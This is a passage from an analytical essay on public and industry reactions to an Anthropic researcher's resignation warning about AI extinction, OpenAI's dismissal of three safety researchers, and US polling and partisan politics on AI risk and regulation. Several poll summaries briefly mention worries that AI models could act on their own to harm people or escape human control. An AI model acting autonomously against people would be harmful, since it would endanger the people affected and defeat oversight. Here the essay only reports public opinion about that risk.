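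Four months is a short time to learn how a company behaves, so the criticism is some reason to doubt what he wrote about Anthropic's culture. It is a much weaker reason now that longer-serving colleagues have confirmed most of his account, and it has no bearing on the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous. His politics matter even less, because a Democratic operative could correctly report what AI researchers believe.

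Critics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo concludes that Coxon had arranged the publicity in advance, which is common for people who leave a company with a message. This is slightly at odds with his statement that he had not been hoping for a big response, but he could have planned the announcement and still believed what it said.

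The table sorts the main responses by whether they dealt with what Coxon claimed or with who he was. Several did both.

| Response | About the claim | About the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Confirms the belief and adds his own estimate | – |
| Amodei | Mostly agrees, but rejects a halt to training | – |
| Marcus | Rejects extinction by 2030 | Defends his record and questions some of his expertise |
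| Benthall | Asks what the hazard is | – |
| Hamiel | Asks how AI would kill everyone | Blames a bubble for his beliefs |
| Hall's security experts | Want tighter oversight because of known incidents | – |
| Axios | Reports the warning | Stresses the equity he gave up |
| Online critics | – | Attack his tenure, seniority and politics |

Cal Newport's response fits neither the sales-pitch portrayal nor the insider portrayal, because he was criticizing the company. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Calling the reply a threat is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing an outcome he wants to prevent. But Newport's reaction points to a concern that both portrayals can miss. If a company's own staff think its product might kill everyone, the public has reason to ask why the company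 is allowed to build it, even if the staff turn out to be wrong.

### What speaking out costs researchers

Unflattering portrayals could make researchers reluctant to say what they think. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the replies from Anthropic staff a "preference cascade", in which people begin to voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see that others share it.

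The replies are some evidence for that description, but the belief was already public, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction in 2023. People may have softened their language more than they hid their views. They may also have softened it for reasons unrelated to reputation, such as not wanting to alarm people with a number they didn't trust.

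Coxon lost his unvested equity in Anthropic, although he kept his equity in OpenAI, and strangers spread false claims about him. But he also became, in Marcus's words, "the media darling of the moment", and the head of the company he had criticised said he mostly agreed with Coxon. His case could encourage or deter a researcher who is deciding whether to speak. Most people who resign with a warning will get much less attention and may lose just as much money.

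There is even less evidence about sceptics. LeCun's appeal to a "silent majority" of scientists implied that many sceptics were keeping quiet, but people may also be silent about a subject because it doesn't interest them. If Marks is right that senior staff at AI companies are more worried than junior staff, a junior employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated may have reason not to tell the boss. That is a plausible guess about incentives, but no testimony from such an employee supports it here.

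A better test would be to ask a large group of AI researchers for their estimates, with a random half answering anonymously and the other half under their own names. If the named half gave lower numbers, fear of looking foolish would be a likely reason. If they gave higher numbers, they might be trying to please worried colleagues. The experiment would need to separate researchers at AI companies from those at universities, since an opinion that is embarrassing in one place may be normal in the other.

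### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

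The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a reasonable rule about confidential information, an employee can break it while trying to help an evaluator, and the company can enforce it more strictly against people whose work it finds inconvenient. To tell whether that happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rule allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it.

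The case is also only indirect evidence of what happens to people who warn of extinction. The dispute is over communication with an evaluator, and Korbak's account does not suggest that OpenAI dismissed him for giving a high p(doom) in public. The case could still make other employees more cautious, because people outside the dispute can't easily tell which conversations about risk are safe. The letter records a fear that this has happened, which is hard to confirm because the employees who would know best would now be the most reluctant to speak.

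## Whether AI risk has become a party-political issue

If Americans worried about extinction from AI mainly because of their politics, Democrats and Republicans should disagree about it sharply, as they do on climate change, where polls commonly find the parties 40 points or more apart on how serious the threat is. Identity-protective cognition would produce the same pattern for AI once each party had a position to protect. A small gap would be evidence that party loyalty isn't the main source of public concern. It wouldn't rule out other identities as a source, such as membership of the Bay Area's AI safety community, and it wouldn't show that the concern is justified.

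### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people have time to study climate models or how neural networks are trained, so many adopt the positions of politicians they trust. Political scientists call the signals politicians send "elite cues". These cues divide the public only if party leaders disagree clearly, and for long enough that ordinary voters notice.

Voters can take years to divide along party lines. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and for most of the next decade Republican and Democratic voters held fairly similar views on global warming. They moved apart after their leaders did. So a small gap between the parties' voters on AI in 2026 could mean that the issue doesn't fit party lines, or only that party leaders began taking positions on it recently.

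### Who thinks AI could destroy humanity

Public First, a London firm, conducted the most useful poll online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

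Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". The ten-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is about a quarter of the usual gap on climate change. Most Trump voters disagree with Trump, who has dismissed warnings about extinction.

Three other polls give figures by party. In *Poll* (2023), the radio station WIOD reported on a YouGov survey of registered voters. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. In early 2026 YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that any technology, not just AI, would end the human race.

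| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is "mostly" or "very" risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |

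Republicans were slightly more worried about AI in 2023, and Democrats are somewhat more worried now. The survey questions differ too much to measure the change precisely, and respondents who call AI "risky for society" could be thinking of lost jobs as easily as extinction. Eom and colleagues found that age mattered more than party in their survey, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 seeing AI as mostly or very risky, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

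Other polls have found concern about AI among the public as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

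YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central (2025) reported that the poll showed most Americans think AI will one day destroy humanity. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least a tenth of respondents must have considered both likely. Someone could believe both if, for example, they expected an AI less intelligent than humans to start a nuclear war. More probably, many people had never considered how the two answers fit together.

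The totals also depend on the strength of the claim in each question. Quinnipiac's 73% were concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and Politico's 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

### Believing in the risk without making it a priority

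*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% of the voters in that poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% thought it likely and included AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. These people were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority, though rounding makes the comparison rough.

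It is too strong to say that voters "don't care" about AI, because a voter who can name only two issues may leave out others that matter to her. When Fox News (2026) let voters rate each worry separately in March 2026, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. But more were concerned about inflation (86%), health care (81%) and petrol prices (80%).

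Extinction isn't the main thing people fear from AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who brought up the film *The Terminator* but worried most about losing his job to self-driving lorries. AI researchers' survey answers follow the same pattern.

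### Support for a pause and for regulation

When Politico's poll offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% agreed that it should continue because advanced AI could bring great benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Much of the support for a pause seems to come from people who would accept a slowdown instead.

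The parties differ more over what to do than over whether there is a danger. The headline of Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* adds that "views on regulation differ". Several polls from 2026 measure these differences. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI for *The Economist* from 9 to 11 May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked 2,140 adults about the same subject from 24 to 28 September. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May about working with other countries. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include questions on regulation from that summer.

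| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI strictly because of its risks | Rutgers, July | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Pause development | The Express Tribune, September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News, May | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
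| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The partisan gap was 5 points on what the rules should be and 22 points on whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. On the second question, respondents were judging a government run by Republicans, yet 58% of Republicans still said it had done too little.

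Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to keep building. Competition with China may explain some of their reluctance to pause. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition highly important. But Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, with majorities in every group.

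The gap on international coordination may matter most in practice. People who warn of extinction mostly want countries to slow down together, but about six in ten Republicans would rather the United States acted independently. Even Republicans who fear AI may oppose a joint slowdown because they distrust treaties.

Rutgers surveys found the clearest sign of partisan thinking. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence had barely moved. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and voters' opinions of the economy often flip in the same way. Rutgers used an opt-in online panel, which is less reliable than a random sample, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be an accident. People's trust in AI may depend partly on which politicians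 they associate with it, even though most people in both parties want strict rules.

### Politicians and campaign money

The Trump administration has given the clearest cue. Trump and his Treasury Secretary have both opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering while he worked in the White House.

Not all Republican politicians oppose state AI laws. The Republican-majority Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year ban on them. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts AI politics into six groups and distinguishes the "Tech Right", which wants one light federal law, from "MAGA Populists".

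Democrats disagree with one another too. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, told followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. But Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the state's SB 1047 in 2024.

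The industry has spent money on both parties, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The network has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republican ones. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish legislators who push for them.

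Groups that favour regulation spent more than the Tech Right. Gage counts $44.4 million by 6 November from super PACs concerned with AI safety or hostile to the industry, and $27.9 million from the Tech Right. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) connects the spending to political divisions within the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties.

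### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in elections that Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, had called the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. The elections turned out to be a poor test of it. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) argues that this was not "the AI election". He thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

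An NBC exit poll is weaker evidence against him than it seems. Gage reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could say the same of any number of issues. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of the effect on electricity bills. And a voter who cared a great deal about AI might still have chosen the party she always does.

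Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First (the campaign group, not the London pollster) called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That claim is hard to assess because Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Showing that industry money hurt these candidates would require comparing them with other Republicans in similar seats. The same problem affects Gage's finding that all 11 candidates targeted by two anti-industry groups were defeated.

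Ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could reject a data centre without rejecting a party. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local measures across ten states went against the industry. Annenberg had found that opposition to nearby data centres rose between its spring and summer surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

However, votes against data centres are seldom about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that far more people expected AI to have a negative than a positive effect on household utility costs (38% to 14%), jobs (58% to 12%) and children's safety online (61% to 11%). Worries like these could explain the votes even if few voters were thinking about loss of control.

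### Where the division runs

Most of the disagreement among Americans about whether AI could destroy humanity is within parties. Six in ten Trump voters and seven in ten Harris voters said there was at least a moderate risk, so party loyalty can't explain most of the public's concern. The conflict is sharpest among politicians, companies and donors, but even there it only partly follows party lines.

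One reason may be that neither party is widely trusted on AI, and voters are less likely to follow cues from a party they don't trust. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

There are signs that AI is becoming a partisan issue. In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) observed that it had not become one, "at least not yet". The partisan gap over whether AI is developing too fast was 9 points in YouGov's May poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Democrats gave almost the same answer both times, while Republican agreement was 14 points lower in September, after Trump had come out against a slowdown. We would expect this pattern if voters were taking cues from party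 leaders. But the pollsters' different methods could also explain the change, and Annenberg, which interviewed mostly the same people twice, found that the gap over regulation went from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer.

The new Congress will provide a better test of whether voters follow their party on AI risk. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, and Trump would have to sign it. If he vetoes a Democratic bill, Republican voters will have a much clearer signal of their party's position than they have had so far. In September 2026, 44% of Trump voters supported a pause. A steep fall after a veto would suggest that many of them were following their party.
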